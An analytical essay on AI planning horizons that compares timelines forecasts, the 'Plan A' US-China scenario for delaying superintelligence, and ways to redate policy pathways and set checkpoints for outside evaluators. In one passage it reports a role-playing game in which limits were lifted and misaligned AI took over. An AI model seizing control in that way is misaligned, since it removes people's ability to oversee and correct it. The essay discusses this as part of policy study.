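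The choice of participants can have a similar effect. About a third of the participants in Partnership on AI's 2026 workshop came from industry, including leading AI companies. Those who objected to pausing AI agents already in use thought it was better to address risks before release, through design and regulation. They may be right regardless of who employs them. But the workshop's rules kept speakers anonymous, so an outsider can't tell whether the objections came mainly from the companies that would have had to pause. The organisers could publish the votes by type of organisation without naming anybody.

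Countries sometimes reject a technology. In 1978 Austrians voted, by a margin of about one percentage point, not to switch on a nuclear power station that the country had already built. Participants in a backcasting exercise who were told to assume that nuclear power had greatly benefited Austria could not have proposed that outcome.

A small change to the AI2050 question would allow such answers: "It is 2050, and society is doing very well. What happened, and how much did AI have to do with it?" One participant might answer that AI systems cured a dozen diseases. Another might say that governments banned the most powerful systems in 2031 and that most of the improvement came from vaccines, cheap electricity and better schools. An AI research fund would find little to fund in the second answer, so the wider question may need a different sponsor.

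## Is 2050 still a useful date for thinking about AI?

The AI2050 question is set 24 years from now. A date that distant suits energy or transport, where change is slow, but some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. If they are right, what people do in the next few years may determine much of what 2050 looks like, and a backcast with one step per decade could miss those years.

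### Why planners look so far ahead

A power station that opens this year may still be running in the 2050s, so a planner who wants a different energy system by 2030 is asking owners to scrap plants that work. By 2050 the owners will have to replace most of today's plants anyway, and the planner only has to persuade them to choose something else. Institutions turn over at a similar speed. In 24 years most of today's senior officials will retire, and a country has time to train a new profession.

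A distant date also frees people from present constraints. A hospital manager planning for 2028 thinks about next year's budget, but nobody has a budget for 2050, so the same manager can ask what the hospital should be for.

Only some of this applies to AI. Companies replace their AI models within months, while data centres, school curricula and benefit systems last for decades. People who stop thinking about this year's budget may also stop thinking about the decisions they need to make this year. The Hungarian panel that imagined 2060 worked out steps for 2050, 2040 and 2025, but none for 2026 to 2039.

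### Who expects what, and when

The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

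Their main evidence is a report on the AI company Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article. It estimated that since October 2025 the combined test scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself now accounts for about 80 per cent of the extra speed. Together these figures give:

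1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

AI's own contribution has therefore sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent under even the most aggressive of the forecasters' models. But both inputs are uncertain. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the 1.9 figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

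Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also gave a short forecast in November, which Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates from an outside panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), which it published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). These forecasts concern different milestones:

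| Who | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, six forecasters | November 2026 | A company prefers AI researchers to the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| The same six | November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", able to do the mental tasks that people typically can | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
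| The institute's median expert | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens this century |
| The institute's median superforecaster | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens this century |

The definitions explain part of the gap. A company could hand its research to AI while most accountants kept their jobs. The institute's milestone requires AI to outdo strong professionals in every such occupation, so a single profession where AI lagged could delay it for years. But the second milestone in the table is about as demanding as the institute's, and the forecasts still differ by some twenty years. The institute also polled its panel about six months before METR's report, and these figures don't show how many members would have changed their minds.

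One person's uncertainty can cover nearly the same range. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates a 25 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs by 2027, a 50 per cent chance by 2034 and a 75 per cent chance by 2045. A planner who considers only 2034 ignores the 25 per cent chance that this happens by 2027 and the equal chance that it hasn't happened by 2045.

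All these forecasts concern what AI will be able to do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that how quickly AI has effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its abilities. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of it automating AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. On this view, hospitals and courts might still be working out how to use AI in the 2040s, and 2050 remains a reasonable date for imagining the results.

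The case for an earlier date is strongest for decisions about the most powerful systems. If AI speeds up AI research, a company with a six-month lead could end up far ahead of everyone else. Its rivals, and perhaps its government, might then have little say over what the company builds. Even if that happens, Kapoor and colleagues could be right about hospitals.

### Starting from a nearer date

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting" in *AI strategy nearcasting* (2022). Nearcasters ask what people should do if transformative AI arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like today's, so they can discuss methods, companies and laws that already exist. In one of Karnofsky's examples, an imagined company called Magma could build transformative AI within a year, and has six months to two years to take precautions before a rival is likely to build it.

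Karnofsky made the assumption to simplify the problem and did not claim that it was the most likely future. A nearcast also doesn't assume a good outcome. To turn one into a backcast, a group would add that Magma's system turned out well and explain how. The main drawback is that a nearcaster has to leave out slow measures, such as training a profession, that might be valuable if the AI takes longer to arrive.

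Scenarios with near dates also age quickly. According to *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), Britain's Government Office for Science first developed a set of scenarios for 2030 in 2023 and published them in April 2025. A new publication followed 14 months later. In one path of *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank CFG, models in 2026 make basic reasoning errors and a shortage of data slows progress. METR's figures are evidence against this. An early miss like this is useful because readers can now discount that path, whereas a mistake about 2045 might go unnoticed for two decades.

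### Plan A, from 2027 to 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, tells the story of "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. According to the project's launch post, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without their action. The dates below also draw on 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, and on Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text.

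| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2027 | The authors' wish list for the US government includes chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers and limits on the computing power companies spend on AI research |
| 2028 | AI is the main topic of the American presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal, and AI development stops for about six months while they set up inspections |
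| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger systems in monitored data centres, under a ceiling that both governments raise together |
| 2033 | Americans start to receive a dividend of $25,000 a year |
| Mid-2030s | Both countries pause at AI about as good as the best human experts, and put it to work on alignment. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs |
| 2040 | Once they are confident that AI is aligned, governments give it the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. People keep control of ordinary policy, and superintelligence follows |

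The deal has to work between governments that don't trust each other. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing ones, and move them to data centres the other side can inspect. Companies publish how they train their systems. New data centres go up in third countries, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new centres, so neither would start a new race with more computing power than it had before the deal.

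The untraced 1.5 per cent of chips help explain the plan's length. The authors estimate that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach runaway progress. Treaties also tend to break down, and better chips will eventually let small groups train dangerous systems, so the two countries have a decade or two to use the deal. The last date is more flexible, as Alexander writes that superintelligence follows soon after the handover only to keep the story moving, and that people could wait until 2100 if the aligned AI systems advised it.

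Kokotajlo and his co-authors assume that their recommendations are followed and then predict the effects, whereas backcasters start by assuming the result. They also tried out their premise in about ten role-playing games, which began with both governments informally willing to make a deal. These went better on average than games without that premise, but some ended badly. In one, the players limited computing power without making research public, so alignment research made little progress. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

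### What critics doubt

Alexander says that in the story America "makes only good choices", while every other country behaves as it naturally would. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten called this premise so fantastic that smaller problems no longer matter. The authors partly agree, giving something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent, which leaves a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that it is still good to recommend good actions to people who probably won't listen.

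The terms of the deal are a harder problem. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would want access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Kokotajlo responds to such worries by saying that the United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout. But Salib (2026) expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be prepared to use threats to bring about a mutual one (*How to Make an AI Deal With China*). Terms that reassure one government therefore alarm the other, and inspectors can't resolve that conflict because they only check whether each side is following terms it has already accepted.

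Other critics question what happens inside the United States. A reader of the launch post asked why the government wouldn't take over unpopular AI companies. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economic argument weak even if one accepts the technological one. In the story, the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70 per cent a year for ten years. RAND's Rising Choir group had found even 16 per cent hard to accept. If growth is much slower, the dividend would have to be much smaller too.

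The first step has some early signs that people can check. In September, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the US and China weren't ready to slow down but had plenty to discuss. On 16 November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, though it didn't call for slower development. Four days later President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. China's record of their meeting gives little more detail, and a promise of guardrails is still far short of letting a rival's inspectors into data centres.

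### Moving the dates

Another of Alexander's readers asked how Plan A would change if AI moved faster or slower than in the story. When Kokotajlo gave the interview in July, his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, before the deal in the story. He also said he now wished the Americans in the story had regulated their own companies first. By November, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They now want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement after it, which changes the order of the steps in the story.

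The same group has shown how to redate a story from evidence. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, had forecast that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They wrote that story forwards, one period at a time, without aiming for a particular ending. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, then found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story. A simple adjustment is:

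new wait = wait in the story ÷ pace

The story came out in April 2025, 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, those 21 months become about 32, which moves the start of the takeoff to December 2027. Its end moves from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimated pace to about 75 per cent, which would bring the start forward to August 2027. Then in November Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the story. The estimates had moved in both directions within two years of publication.

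A single multiplier can't redate a whole pathway, because laws and training don't speed up when AI does. Suppose that in 2022 a government wrote a pathway to a 2050 in which everyone shares the gains from AI and people can still overrule it. We can use real evidence to redate this hypothetical pathway.

| Step | Date set in 2022 | Date in late 2026 | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers spend much of their time managing AI agents | 2032 | Already happening | Kokotajlo described it in July |
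| Inspectors finish training, and a law requires them to test powerful systems | 2034 | 2034 | Recruitment began this year, and the work still takes eight years |
| AI takes over AI research | 2040 | Possibly 2027 | Lifland and colleagues' forecast |
| AI can do most office work, and a public dividend replaces lost wages | 2046 | Before 2028, around 2050, or in between | Forecasters disagree |
| The vision | 2050 | 2050 | The government still wants the same things |

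The useful figure is the slack between a safeguard and the event it has to precede:

slack = date of the event − date the safeguard is ready

In the 2022 version, the inspectors finish training in 2034, six years before AI takes over AI research in 2040. If AI takes over in 2027 instead, they finish seven years too late. Moving every date 13 years earlier would put the end of their training in 2021, which has already passed, so the government needs a different step. For example, it could pass a temporary rule in 2027 that gives existing outside evaluators access to the companies' systems until the inspectors are ready.

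Ministers can adopt the rule without settling who is right about the date. Suppose the evaluators cost $20 million a year, or $140 million over seven years, and would prevent $2 billion of damage if AI took over AI research before 2034. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of AI taking over by then is above 7 per cent (140 ÷ 2,000). A minister who is 90 per cent sure it will happen later should still pay, because that leaves a 10 per cent chance.

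### One distant aim and one near checkpoint

The same government could keep 2050 for its aims and use a nearer date for its decisions. The aims should describe what people want without depending on a particular technology. For example, one aim could be that anyone can appeal an AI system's decision to a person with the power to reverse it. That right could matter as much if change is slow as if AI runs most of the economy.

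Considering only a near date would leave out some choices about aims. Kokotajlo says that the far-future ending of Plan A freaked out many readers, and he hopes they will work out what they would prefer. Someone who doesn't want AI to have the final say over nuclear weapons in 2040 has a reason to ask for different terms in 2029.

The checkpoint would normally come two to five years out, but here the government should choose the end of 2028, because a checkpoint in 2031 would fall after the dates in the shortest forecasts. By the end of 2028, outside evaluators should have tested every leading system and published the results. If they haven't, ministers have to say which company refused or which law was missing, and what they will do about it.

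The government also needs a rule for when to revise the plan. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group planned to update its forecasts every quarter. Rewriting the plan after every update would take up most of officials' time. They could instead change its dates only when a new forecast changes whether a safeguard will be ready in time. For example, the inspectors will be ready in 2034, so officials would change the dates if the forecast moved from 2040 to 2029. They wouldn't change them again if it then moved to 2027, because the inspectors would already be late, though the temporary rule might become more urgent.

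The aims should be harder to change than the dates. If ministers could revise them at any time, they might quietly drop the right of appeal once it became expensive, much as some of the Dutch visions shifted to suit new partners. They could allow changes to the aims only at a checkpoint, with published reasons. An election should trigger an early review of the dates and steps, since a new government can end a temporary rule, as the new administration did in the role-playing game.

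This design would still fail if AI took over AI research in 2027 and the government didn't notice until the end of 2028. Outsiders can't easily see it happening, and METR needed weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff to make its estimate. The temporary rule should require companies to report every three months how much of their research is done by AI, and let the evaluators check the figures.
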